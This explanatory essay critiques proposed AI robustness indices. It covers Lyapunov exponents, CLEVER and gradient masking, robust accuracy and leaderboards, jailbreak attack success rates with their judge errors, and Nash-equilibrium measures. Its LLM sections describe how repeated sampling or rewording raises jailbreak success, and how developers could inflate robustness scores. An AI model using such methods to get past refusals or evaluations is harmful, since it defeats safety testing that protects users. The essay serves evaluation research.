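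Choosing the input at random creates another problem. A random point in the space of all images looks like television static, and the slope there may differ greatly from the slope at a real cheque. A second random point may also give a different score.

Most of these faults could be repaired by fixing the units, using the largest singular value, averaging over real inputs and agreeing on a value for t. The deeper problem is that the slope alone doesn't determine how much an attacker has to change the input. A steep output can be safe if the right answer has a big enough lead over the alternatives, which is why CLEVER, a robustness score that Kereopa-Yorke cites, combines an estimate of the slope with the size of the lead.

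### High exponents near decision boundaries

Even so, finite-time exponents carry some information about errors. Storm and colleagues first trained networks to classify points on a plane as inside or outside a circle. When they plotted the exponent at each point, they found *ridges*, lines along which the exponent was higher than on either side. The ridges followed the *decision boundary*, where the network switches from one answer to the other. This makes sense because the network has to change its output a lot over the short distance between training points on opposite sides.

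They then trained a network with 16 hidden layers of 20 neurons on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, and it reached 98.88% accuracy. The images formed ten clusters, one for each digit. Exponents were small or negative in the middle of a cluster and larger around its edges. The network misclassified more test images where the exponent was higher. When the researchers gradually altered a 9 until the network classified it as a 4, the exponent rose as the image approached the boundary between the two digits and fell again on the other side.

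A bank could perhaps use the exponent to decide which cheques to send to a clerk, but it would need to work better than existing measures of uncertainty. Storm and colleagues also trained ten networks from different starting weights and measured how uncertain their combined predictions were. This uncertainty rose with the exponent, so the exponent may add little information.

The correlation also compares inputs to one network, while an index such as LEAIS has to compare different networks. A finding about width suggests that the correlation can't safely be assumed to hold between networks. As Storm and colleagues increased the number of neurons per layer, the ridges gradually disappeared, and the exponent approached the same value at every input. The wide networks still classified the points, because with enough neurons, a network can spread its inputs over so many dimensions that the final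 layer can separate them on its own. Such a network still has boundaries for an attacker to cross, but the exponent no longer indicates where they are. The researchers suggest that narrow and wide networks may differ in how susceptible they are to attack, but they didn't test this.

### Lowering the exponent in training

If high exponents cause vulnerability, lowering them should make a network harder to fool. In *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026) tried lowering them in two small examples by adding a penalty for high exponents to the usual training. A *neural ODE* is a network in which the state flows continuously through time instead of jumping from layer to layer, so the length of time is at least well defined, and here it was 10 units. The task was to separate two interlocking crescents of points on a plane, with 4,000 training points.

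Applying the penalty over the whole 10 units in the first example lowered exponents by similar amounts almost everywhere, but the network classified the plane almost exactly as before. The final layer, which the exponent didn't cover, had adjusted to the smaller differences between states. This is the logit example in reverse, and it happened without anybody trying to cheat. If a company's product had to meet a limit on such an exponent, ordinary training might meet it without making the product any harder to fool.

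Penalising only the first 2 units had more effect. The ridge faded around the middle of the plane, and the band of points where the network's output was uncertain widened. A second network with a different structure gave a similar result when the penalty covered the first 6 units. Kuehn and Wöhrer conclude that this improves robustness against adversarial attack.

Kuehn and Wöhrer support their claim with plots and don't report attack success rates. A wider region of uncertainty doesn't necessarily move the decision boundary, so the same small change might still flip the network's answer, but with less confidence. They point out that this could make attacks easier to detect, which would be useful if someone acts on the low confidence. The experiments use only two input coordinates, and image classifiers are left to future work.

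### The same decisions with different exponents

Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, prove that two classifiers can make identical decisions and still have quite different exponents. In a simple case of their result, a sensor produces two equally common kinds of reading. Each kind follows a bell curve with a variance of 1, one centred on –1 and the other on +1. The best possible decision boundary is at 0. The important quantity is α, the distance between the centres divided by the variance, which here is 2.

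Suppose engineers train two classifiers perfectly on unlimited data. One uses *cross-entropy*, a standard training loss that heavily penalises confident mistakes, and its logit for a reading x is αx, or 2x. The other uses *squared error*, which penalises the squared difference between the output and a target of –1 or +1, and its output is tanh(αx/2), or tanh(x). Both outputs have the same sign as x, so the classifiers always agree.

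| Distance from the boundary | Slope of the cross-entropy logit | Slope of the squared-error output | Change that brings either classifier to its boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.42 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.07 | 2 |

With t = 1, LEAIS is 0.69 for the cross-entropy classifier at every point measured. For the squared-error classifier, it is 0 at the boundary and –2.65 at a distance of 2. The squared-error classifier therefore always scores as more stable on LEAIS, even though an attacker needs exactly the same change to fool either one.

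Taking the lead into account only partly solves this. If the slope stayed constant, the distance to the boundary would be the output divided by its slope. At a true distance of 2, this gives 4/2 = 2 for the cross-entropy classifier, which is correct. For the squared-error classifier, it gives 0.96/0.07, or nearly 14, about seven times the true distance, because the curve is almost flat at that point but gets much steeper toward the boundary. A guarantee would need a limit on the slope all the way to the boundary, not just its value at the start.

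Panahi and colleagues use the same ratio as evidence of robustness in another experiment. They adjusted a small network to concentrate stretching near its boundary, and the median ratio rose from 0.95 to 2.18 while accuracy stayed at about 97%. But the adjustment also penalised changes to the network's outputs to keep the boundary in place, so part of the rise may come from flatter slopes rather than a greater distance to the nearest error. Attacking both the original and adjusted networks would show how much of the rise comes from flatter slopes.

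The theorems assume perfect training, but small networks seem to come close to this. In a simulation with α = 2, a network with four hidden neurons learned probabilities whose average slope peaked at 0.507, compared with a predicted 0.5.

Boundaries don't always have higher exponents than their surroundings, either. With three classes whose centres form an equilateral triangle, the exponent of the probabilities is lower on parts of the boundary than on either side. This happens where two classes tie as the most likely, each with a probability between 33% and about 38%, and the third is nearly as likely. Panahi and colleagues believe nobody had reported such a case before, and they confirmed it in a trained network.

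Measurements inside the network can also mislead, because a hidden layer can stretch differences that the final layer ignores. In one of their examples, the total stretching rises from 1.01 at the boundary to 2.04 at a distance of 1, while the part that affects the decision falls from 1 to 0.42. An exponent for the hidden layer would therefore be larger away from the boundary, even though the decision is more sensitive at the boundary.

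### Language models and their own output

A language model has actual time steps, because it adds each token it produces to its input before producing the next, whereas treating a classifier's layers as time steps is only an analogy. Small differences in a language model can feed back and grow over these steps, and Lyapunov exponents describe this kind of process.

Some research on language models still looks at layers. In *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Li, Leng and colleagues (2025) slightly changed one internal number in a 40-layer model they call Qwen2-14B and measured the resulting difference in the next layer's output. They define a *quasi-Lyapunov exponent* as the logarithm of the growth in the difference, divided by the number of layers it has passed through. In their main illustration, with the input "Cats are animals", differences mostly shrank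 in the early layers and grew in the deep ones. They also define an exponent for the growth of differences from token to token, but report no measurements of it.

The growth in deep layers is hard to interpret because the model's internal numbers also grow. Li and colleagues found that they grow by about 32% per layer in the first ten layers and 8% per layer in most of the rest, so a difference that merely grew in proportion would count as divergence. They also set the smallest 5% of the numbers in each layer's output to zero, and the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by more than 20%. They interpret this as the sensitivity typical of chaos, but altering 5% of the numbers at every layer is a large intervention, and it can break a system that isn't chaotic.

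In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) followed a model from token to token. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that reasons in text before it answers, and had it always choose the most probable token so that identical inputs should give identical outputs. They made tiny changes to the numbers that represent the prompt, let the model generate text, and compared its internal states with those of an unaltered run.

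The differences grew in jumps. In about 90% of pairs, the two runs at first chose the same tokens, and the measured distance between them could shrink, which gave a negative exponent. Then the runs chose different tokens and quickly moved apart, and the exponent became positive. The sign of the exponent thus depended on when the researchers measured it. They conclude that the jumps prevent a robust estimate of a single overall exponent, and recommend counting the tokens until two runs first differ.

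This count depended on the length of the model's attention window. When each token could attend only to itself, the runs never separated. They separated almost at once with very short windows, never with medium ones, and after a delay with long ones. With medium windows, the altered prompt left the window before it had changed any token. Changing this one setting can therefore make the same model sensitive or insensitive to a change in the prompt.

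Jaca and colleagues found that, within a single pass through the layers, differences grew quickly in the first few layers, levelled off and then shrank in the last ones. This is almost the reverse of what Li and colleagues report. The models and measurement methods differ, so the results may not contradict each other, but together they make it hard to say which layers are "unstable".

### Chaos that depends on temperature

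The clearest exponents come from *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026). A language model normally chooses one token from a list of probabilities, but Jones instead fed the model an average of all possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Some recent reasoning methods do something similar. The average can change by arbitrarily small amounts, so the jumps between tokens disappear. Jones also kept the prompt fixed and fed back only one averaged token at a time. The same rule therefore applies at every step and the states stay within a bounded region, so Oseledets' theorem guarantees that exponents exist for almost every state in the long-run pattern.

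Jones studied 15 models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2 and Llama-3 families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. He varied the *temperature*, which controls how evenly a model spreads its probabilities over tokens. He also varied the strength of *steering*, which adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal state to push it towards a topic such as philosophy. In all three families, these two settings could move the loop between repeating the same text forever and wandering chaotically.

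Jones mapped the smallest Qwen2.5 model in detail over a small range of temperatures, with steering between about 6% and 8% of the size of a typical internal state. About 30% of these settings counted as chaotic, and in most of the others the model settled into a repeating loop. Chaotic and repeating settings lay side by side along an intricate boundary, so a slight change of temperature could turn a positive exponent into a negative one.

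Lowering the temperature can make the loop more or less sensitive. It amplifies differences between the model's scores for tokens, which tends to increase sensitivity, but it also concentrates probability on the leading token, which makes the average harder to shift. The second effect is stronger when one token is well ahead. Near a tie between leading tokens, sensitivity can be very high. Steering changes which tokens are likely candidates.

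It is less clear how exponents vary with the prompt. Jones's maps keep one prompt fixed, and Jaca and colleagues doubt that a robust overall exponent can be estimated for ordinary text generation. But the prompt affects which tokens compete, so there is good reason to expect exponents to vary with it. Anyone reporting a LEAIS value for "the model" would have to specify the prompts, the temperature, any steering and the length of the run, and a developer could change the score by changing a setting.

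In Jones's loop, the exponent does predict how likely small rounding differences are to change the text. Computers often process several requests together in a batch, and the grouping slightly changes how they round numbers. When Jones changed only the grouping, the text changed in 173 of 192 chaotic loops but only 7 of 192 repeating ones. The chaotic runs separated at about the rate their exponents implied. This is a meaningful kind of stability for someone who needs the same answer every time, such as an auditor who has to reproduce a decision. However, Jones warns that ordinary generation, in which the text keeps getting longer, is a different system.

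### Sensitivity and vulnerability

Sensitivity of this kind isn't the same as vulnerability. Suppose a model asked for help with a crime replies "I can't help with that", but after a tiny change to the prompt it replies "Sorry, that isn't something I can assist with" and suggests a counsellor. The two texts diverge completely, but the model refuses both times. Another model that gave the same dangerous instructions however the request was worded would look very stable but be much less safe.

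Attackers also look for a change that produces the result they want, rather than making changes at random. They usually have to make it by choosing words, and someone who can only type can't make the tiny numerical changes used in the experiments by Jaca and colleagues. Li and colleagues explicitly distinguish their changes from adversarial attacks.

Sensitivity could still help an attacker who can try many times. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 1% of a model's possible replies to a forbidden request contain the forbidden information. If every small rewording produces a fresh and unrelated reply, an attacker who tries 100 rewordings has a 63% chance of getting the information at least once. If the model always gives nearly the same reply, repeated attempts add little. Sensitivity helps the attacker here only because some of the possible replies were unsafe to begin with. It could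 also hinder an attacker who needs one exact output, such as a specific command to another program, because a sensitive model is hard to control.

Researchers could test whether the Lyapunov exponent predicts vulnerability. They would measure how quickly replies diverge for many forbidden requests, attack the model on the same requests, and check whether attacks succeed in fewer attempts where replies diverge faster. They would have to compare requests that the model is equally likely to refuse at the first attempt, because otherwise a high exponent might only reflect that the model already refuses inconsistently.

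## Scores based on attacks: perturbation size, robust accuracy and attack success rate

A slope only indirectly indicates how far an attacker has to move an input. Security researchers more often measure that distance directly, or attack a system and count how often they succeed. These scores are closer than SCI or LEAIS to what a bank or a regulator wants to know, and researchers have used them long enough to learn how they go wrong.

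### The smallest change that causes an error

For one cheque and one reader, the *smallest adversarial perturbation* is the size of the smallest change to the image that changes the reader's answer. The larger it is, the harder it is for the forger to fool the reader.

Researchers usually measure the size of a perturbation with one of three *norms*. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. Suppose a cheque image has 10,000 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. Darkening every pixel by 0.01 is a change of 0.01 in L∞, 1 in L2 and 100 in L1. Darkening one pixel by 0.9 is a change of 0.9 in all three. The faint overall darkening is the smaller change in L∞, but the single dark pixel is smaller in L2 and L1. One cheque reader can be harder to fool than another when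 perturbations are measured in one norm, and easier to fool when they are measured in a different one.

Testers usually can't compute the smallest perturbation exactly for a large network, but they can find upper and lower bounds for it. A successful attack gives only an upper bound. If testers fool the reader with a change of 0.5, the smallest perturbation is at most 0.5, but it could be much less, since they may have missed a change of 0.1 that also works. A *certificate* gives a lower bound, because it is a proof that no change below a certain size can work. If a certificate rules out every change below 0.05, the smallest perturbation lies between 0.05 and 0.5.

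Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, prove a certificate of this kind. It uses a *Lipschitz constant*, the largest ratio of output change to input change over a region. They divide the right answer's lead over each wrong answer by the Lipschitz constant of that lead. The smallest result is a lower bound on the change an attacker needs.

The squared-error classifier from the previous section, for example, has an output of 0.96 at a distance of 2 from the boundary, and its slope is never more than 1. No change smaller than 0.96 can therefore flip its answer. This bound is valid but less than half the real distance, because the calculation assumes the steepest slope all the way to the boundary. The exact Lipschitz constant of a large network is hard to compute, so Weng and colleagues proposed estimating it.

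### CLEVER

Their score, CLEVER, doesn't depend on any particular attack. Suppose a reader correctly classifies a cheque image as a 1, and the bank wants to know how far the image is from being read as a 7. CLEVER takes four steps:

1. Compute the lead of "1" over "7" on the original image.
2. Pick 1,024 random images within a set distance of the original, calculate how steeply the lead changes at each, and keep only the steepest slope. Do this 500 times, which gives 500 record slopes from 512,000 images.
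3. Fit an extreme-value distribution to the 500 records and use its upper end as an estimate of the Lipschitz constant.
4. Divide the lead by this estimate. If the result is larger than the distance within which the images were picked, use that distance instead.

The third step is needed because the steepest slope in a sample is nearly always below the true maximum, so using it directly would make the network look too robust. According to extreme value theory, if the distribution of the largest of many independent draws converges, it converges to one of three families. Because the slope has a limit, the relevant family is the reverse Weibull, the only one with a finite upper end. In an invented example where the lead is 6, the steepest sampled slope is 2.7 and the fitted upper end is 3, the CLEVER score is 6/3 = 2.

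Weng and colleagues compared CLEVER with a strong attack on three networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The table gives their results for 100 images when the attack aimed at a randomly chosen wrong answer. Perturbation sizes are in the L2 norm.

| Network | Average change found by the attack | Average CLEVER score | Images where CLEVER exceeded the attack's change |
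|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.647 | 0.299 | 2% |
| MobileNet | 0.603 | 0.439 | 2% |
| Inception-v3 | 0.595 | 0.466 | 23% |

The average CLEVER scores are smaller than the attack's average changes, as lower bounds should be. But on 23% of the images, CLEVER gave Inception-v3 a score larger than a change that had already made it misclassify the image. Those scores are not valid lower bounds, although Weng and colleagues add that the differences were fairly small.

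The two measures also rank the networks in opposite orders. Either or both orders could be wrong. The attack may have worked badly on ResNet-50, or its CLEVER score may be too low, and the attack's averages are close enough that chance could have changed their order. When the attack targeted the least likely or most likely wrong answer, both measures ranked the same network as most robust but put the other two in opposite orders.

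CLEVER did better at tracking deliberate changes to a network. Weng and colleagues applied two defences to each of two smaller networks. In three of the four cases, the CLEVER score and the size of the perturbation needed for the attack moved in the same direction. In the fourth, on handwritten digits, CLEVER rose from 0.721 to 0.833 while the perturbation size fell from 1.500 to 1.337.

### The staircase

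Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that CLEVER estimates a bound but doesn't guarantee it. His counterexample rounds each pixel's brightness up to the next of 255 levels before passing the image to an ordinary, easily fooled network. The picture looks the same, and the network is about as easy to fool as before. But the rounding function is flat except at its jumps, so the slope at a randomly chosen image is zero. CLEVER therefore treats the network as constant and gives it the highest score the settings allow.

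CLEVER applies only to functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, and a staircase has none because it jumps. To meet this condition, Goodfellow replaced each jump with a very steep ramp, but random sampling still misses the ramps if they are narrow enough. Suppose a system has a single number as its input, and each ramp takes up a billionth of a step. There would be about a 99.95% chance that all 512,000 sampled points miss the ramps, even though the slope on a ramp is a billion times the average.

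He also pointed out that computers round the numbers they store, so part of a network can become so flat that the computer rounds its slope to exactly zero. CLEVER gives no warning of this, so a good score could mean that the network is robust or that the calculation has failed.

These are all cases of *gradient masking*, in which a model's slopes no longer help find adversarial examples, though the examples still exist. Gradient masking was already a known problem for attacks, and Goodfellow showed that it affects CLEVER too. LEAIS has the same problem, since it would also measure a slope of zero on the staircase.

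Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that their score is a tool for engineers who can see how the network processes its input. Such an engineer knows that the rounding step barely changes the image, so she can calculate slopes as if the step passed the image on unchanged. Weng and colleagues also said that CLEVER uses the logits, which avoids one common cause of vanishing slopes.

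They tested this on a 121-layer network with two transformations that mask gradients. One reduced each colour channel from 8 bits to 3, and the other applied JPEG compression. The masking no longer raised the score, which for randomly chosen wrong answers averaged 0.356 without any transformation, 0.262 with fewer colours and 0.278 with compression.

The reply shows that an engineer can correct for masking that she knows about. It doesn't make CLEVER a guarantee, and the results for Inception-v3 show that CLEVER can fail as one even without a staircase. Masking can also be hard to spot. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, notes that some networks appear to learn it in training, without any design feature that causes it. An engineer who is honestly checking her own network can still learn something from CLEVER. But a regulator who relied on it would have to trust each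 company to find and remove every source of masking in its product, even though leaving the masking in would improve the company's score.

### Robust accuracy

The smallest perturbation is defined for a single input, but an index has to cover the whole system. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under every perturbation up to a stated size.

Suppose a bank tests an AI cheque reader on 1,000 cheques (the figures are invented). The reader gets 950 right, and testers then find small changes that fool it on 200 of those. The bank might report a robust accuracy of 75%, but the true figure could be lower, because better testers might fool it on more. If certificates cover 600 of the 1,000, the true robust accuracy is between 60% and 75%.

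Published figures usually come from attacks alone, so they depend on how good the attacks were. AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, reduces this problem by giving every model the same demanding test. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports one training method's robust accuracy as 51.31% under a common attack and 42.43% under AutoAttack, with the same limit on perturbation size.

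Gradient masking can make the gap far larger. Gomes trained one network on adversarial examples from a simple attack. The network correctly classified 71% of unaltered images, 77% of images altered by that attack, and 88.5% when the attack could make changes twice as large. An attack that raises a model's accuracy is a poor test of its robustness. Under AutoAttack, the same network's accuracy was 0%.

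One known sign of masking is that accuracy doesn't fall as the permitted changes grow. Another is that attackers who can't see the model's gradients do better than those who can. A third is that the model still classifies some images correctly under an attack with no size limit, even though such an attacker could replace the image with a picture of something else. In Gomes's tests, one published defence had an accuracy of 73.5% under an ordinary attack with a size limit, 39% under AutoAttack and still 4% under an unlimited attack.

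Automatic checks can help detect gradient masking. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that one check detected 11 of 12 configurations known to mask gradients. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 64% to nearly 100%.

### Leaderboards in 2025 and 2026

RobustBench, the best-known public leaderboard, ranks image classifiers by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack, which is still its standard tool according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). RobustBench's main list uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and allows L∞ changes of up to 8/255. Each pixel's red, green and blue values, which run from 0 to 255, can therefore each change by up to 8.

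*VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust models on this list, published from 2018 to 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a model by Bartoldson and colleagues first. The 98 models include none from 2025 or 2026, which suggests that the ranking has changed little in the past two years.

The leaderboard mostly compares models specially trained to resist attack. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that AutoAttack reduces the accuracy of nearly all other models to below 10%, so the paper used weaker attacks for its comparisons. A buyer choosing between two ordinary classifiers would learn from AutoAttack that both are easy to fool, but perhaps not which is worse. *Beyond Accuracy* also cites earlier criticism that AutoAttack's changes are easy to detect. A system that screens its inputs might therefore be safer than its score suggests.

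Developers can also fit a defence too closely to a fixed test. Attackers who adapt their methods to a particular defence have often broken it partly or completely, even when it had withstood earlier attacks. RobustBench therefore invites outsiders to supplement its AutoAttack results with results from attacks adapted to a particular model, in case new defences are too closely fitted to AutoAttack.

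### When robustness curves cross

Even a perfectly measured robust accuracy describes only one perturbation size. In *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) proposed plotting the share of inputs an attacker can make a model get wrong against the maximum perturbation size allowed. This *robustness curve* shows whether a model fails gradually or all at once as that limit increases.

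Two such curves can cross, in which case the perturbation size chosen determines which model has the higher robust accuracy. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, attacked five CIFAR-10 classifiers that had the same small architecture but were trained differently. They reported error rates, which are converted to robust accuracy in the table.

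| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| A loss function designed for robustness | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Wider margins plus adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Wider margins in several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Among the four robust methods, adversarial training ranks first at 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255, all sizes that fall within the range researchers commonly use. These figures come from attacks, so better attacks could change them, but rankings can change with perturbation size even when there is no measurement error. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two sets of perturbation sizes with no size in common, one can construct data and two classifiers so that the first classifier does better at every size in one set and the second does better at every size in the other.

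Of 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results for only one perturbation size, which isn't enough for readers to notice such a crossing.

A threshold at one perturbation size could also distort training. On two of the datasets that Risse and colleagues studied, the robustness curve bends at about the size used in training. The researchers suggest this may be a sign of overfitting, in which training moves the decision boundary just beyond that size and no further. If a product standard specified 8/255, companies would have a reason to train their models this way, and attacks with perturbations of 9/255 might often succeed.

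Averaging the smallest successful perturbation over all inputs avoids the need to choose a size. Gomes defines a network's robustness as such an average, with each change measured relative to the size of its image. But an average can hide weak inputs. Suppose one cheque reader can be fooled by a change of 10 on half of its cheques and a change of only 0.1 on the other half, while fooling a rival reader takes a change of 5 on every cheque. The first reader's average is slightly higher, at 5.05 against 5, but a forger who can choose which cheque to alter would find it much easier to fool.

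The norm also matters. Göpfert and colleagues show that changing the norm only stretches or compresses the curve for a classifier with a straight decision boundary. For a curved boundary, it can change the curve's shape. When *Auto-ART* compared ten RobustBench models across norms, the average gap to the worst case was 23.5 percentage points. A bank that doesn't know what kind of change a forger will make should look at results for the worst norm rather than the leaderboard's norm.

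### A perfect score for an untrained model

Some scores divide a model's accuracy under attack by its accuracy on unaltered inputs, to separate robustness from general accuracy. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2020), in *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training*, use this ratio but warn that an untrained model would get a perfect score. A model that guesses among ten digits is right about 10% of the time, with or without an attack, so its ratio is 1. A good cheque-reading model whose accuracy falls from 98% to 90% under attack has a ratio of only 0.92.

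Laugros and colleagues therefore compare ratios only between models with similar accuracy on unaltered inputs. This rule is sensible for an experiment, but a public index has to rank products whose accuracy differs, so it would need to report both accuracies.

### Attack success rate for language models

Robust accuracy is harder to define for a language model. The attacker can rewrite the whole request, so the size of the change means little, and there is seldom a single correct reply. Testers instead report an *attack success rate*, the share of their attack goals, such as getting instructions for a particular crime, that a judge decides they have met. The judge is usually another language model.

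Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that many comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions people draw from them. They treat a measured rate as an estimate of a probability that depends on what counts as success, what attackers want, and what they can do. They consider two rates comparable if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing (*conceptual coherence*) and the measured rates are good estimates of them (*measurement validity*).

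A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail the first condition, however many patients took part. Chouldechova and colleagues found the same kind of mistake in a comparison of two attack methods on one model. The researchers who ran it reported success rates of 89% for their own method and 31% for its rival. But they had collected 392 replies per goal with their own method and used the most promising one, and had collected only one reply per goal with the rival.

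Repeated tries add up quickly, as with the rewordings in the previous section. If each independent try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is

1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98

The same weakness can appear as an attack success rate of 1% or 98%, depending on how many tries the test allows. The right number depends on the threat model, since some attackers get only a few tries and others can make thousands.

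One can't convert the success rate for a single try into the rate for many tries without knowing how the chance of success varies between requests. Suppose two models each give a forbidden reply 20% of the time on average. One always complies with a fifth of the requests and never with the rest, so its rate is still 20% after 49 tries at each request. The other has a 20% chance of complying with each request on each try, so its rate after 49 tries is almost 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this in Meta's Llama 2 models. As they raised the temperature, the rate for single replies stayed at about 20% except at the highest settings, but the rate for the best of 49 replies rose.

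Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how much repetition alone can achieve. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods, the best method reached an 88% success rate on the smallest Llama 2 chat model, with about 50 tries per goal. They sent the same 160 requests without any jailbreak, sampled 50 replies to each, and got 83%. The judges weren't identical, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, a method that needs 50 tries should beat 50 plain requests before anyone calls it effective.

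### Harmless requests and unreliable judges

Rates can also mislead when the tests don't measure what they are meant to. The 160 requests were supposed to violate the usage policies of major AI companies, but one was for an explanation of how subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering the ten requests about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be acceptable in two. The earlier study had reported success rates above 80% in this category for two OpenAI models. A model would have scored better by refusing harmless questions, even though answering them isn't unsafe.

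The judge's mistakes cause a further problem. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems have the same true success rate of 50% and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. The table shows this example with 100 attempts on each system.

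| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 50 | 50 |
| Real successes that the judge counts | 38 | 45 |
| Failures that the judge counts as successes | 8 | 15 |
| Replies that the judge gets right | 80 | 80 |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

System B looks considerably less safe, but the only difference is in the kind of mistake the judge makes. Using the same judge for both systems doesn't prevent this, and neither does checking that the judge is equally accurate on both.

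If testers know both error rates for a system, they can correct its measured rate by subtracting the FPR and dividing by the difference between the TPR and the FPR. This gives (0.46 − 0.16)/(0.76 − 0.16) for system A and (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) for system B, both of which equal 50%. To find the error rates, testers have to check a sample of each system's replies by hand, which Chouldechova and colleagues say researchers rarely do.

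False positives matter most for the safest models. With system A's error rates, a model with a true attack success rate of 1% would have a measured rate of about 17%, nearly all of it due to the judge's errors. Cutting the true rate from 1% to 0.1% would barely change the measured rate.

The choice of judge can even reverse a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an experiment on two of Anthropic's older models. When the judge followed fixed rules, the attack succeeded on 24% of goals with Claude Haiku and 40% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When ChatGPT was the judge, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

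None of this applies to testers who are only looking for failures to fix. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt such work from their criticism, because one confirmed successful attack proves that a failure is possible, however many tries it took.

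## Nash equilibrium and exploitability as measures of strategic robustness

An attack success rate measures how a system did against particular attackers. Game theorists study how it would do against the best possible attacker, who knows the system and has adapted to it. Kereopa-Yorke tries to capture this with his third measure, Nash Equilibrium Robustness (NER). His formula doesn't work, but game theory already has a measure, called exploitability, that captures much of what he wanted to measure.

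### Matching pennies

In the game of *matching pennies*, Anna and Ben each put down a penny at the same moment, showing heads or tails. If the coins match, Anna wins Ben's penny, and if they don't, Ben wins hers. The *payoff* in each round is +1 for the winner and –1 for the loser.

A *pure strategy* always makes the same choice, such as heads. A *mixed strategy* chooses at random with fixed probabilities, such as heads 60% of the time. A *best response* is a strategy that does as well as possible against the opponent's strategy. If Anna always shows heads, Ben's best response is always to show tails.

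At a *Nash equilibrium*, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, so neither gains by changing strategy alone. Matching pennies has no equilibrium in pure strategies, because Ben would rather have chosen differently whenever the coins match, and Anna would whenever they don't. But if both toss their coins fairly, each breaks even on average and can't do better by switching. This is the game's only equilibrium.

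Security often has the same structure. If a bank inspects only cheques above $1,000, forgers will write cheques for $999. If it inspects a random selection instead, no amount is sure to escape inspection.

### What NER measures

Kereopa-Yorke defines NER as

NER(A) = minᵢ min ‖sᵢ − sᵢ′‖

where sᵢ is player i's equilibrium strategy and sᵢ′ is a different strategy that the player could switch to. The bars stand for the distance between the two, and the second minimum is over all choices of sᵢ′. For example, one can write a fair toss as (0.5, 0.5) and "always heads" as (1, 0), which puts them 0.71 apart. Since NER is meant to be the smallest deviation that breaks the equilibrium, a higher value should mean a more robust system.

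The formula doesn't specify what counts as breaking the equilibrium. If every deviation counts, a player can deviate by as little as he likes, so NER is zero for every system.

If only deviations that benefit the player who makes them count, the formula takes the minimum of an empty set at a Nash equilibrium, because by definition no such deviations exist there.

One could also say that a player breaks the equilibrium by giving another player a reason to change. This definition again gives zero in matching pennies, because if Anna shows heads even 50.1% of the time, Ben does better by always showing tails. It can give a positive number when every player strictly prefers the equilibrium. If everyone drives on the right, for example, a driver should keep right unless an oncoming car is more likely than not to be on the left. The oncoming driver's strategy would have to move by 0.71, which is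 a reasonable measure of how firmly the convention holds.

A firm equilibrium can still be terrible for one side. Suppose forging is profitable whether or not the bank inspects cheques, and inspecting always costs the bank more than it saves. Forgers then always forge, the bank never inspects, and neither side has a reason to change even if the other does. By this reading the equilibrium is as robust as it can be, but the bank keeps losing money to forgers.

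Because NER is hard to compute exactly, Kereopa-Yorke suggests estimating it as

NER_est(A) = minᵢ ‖sᵢ − BRᵢ(s)‖

where BRᵢ(s) is player i's best response to what everybody is currently doing. The strategies could come from a process such as *fictitious play*, in which each player repeatedly responds to the opponent's average behaviour so far.

At an equilibrium, every player is playing a best response. If some player has only one best response, that response is the player's current strategy, so the distance between them is zero, and so is the estimate. In matching pennies, every strategy is an equally good response to a fair toss, so the estimate depends on how the software breaks ties. It is 0 if the software returns the fair toss and 0.71 if it returns "always heads".

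Now suppose that Anna and Ben both show heads 60% of the time, which isn't an equilibrium. Anna's best response is to show heads every time, which is a distance of 0.57 from her current strategy. Ben's is to show tails every time, which is a distance of 0.85 from his. The estimate is the smaller of the two, 0.57. It therefore roughly measures how far the players are from an equilibrium, not how much effort it would take to break one, so treating a higher value as more robust is backwards.

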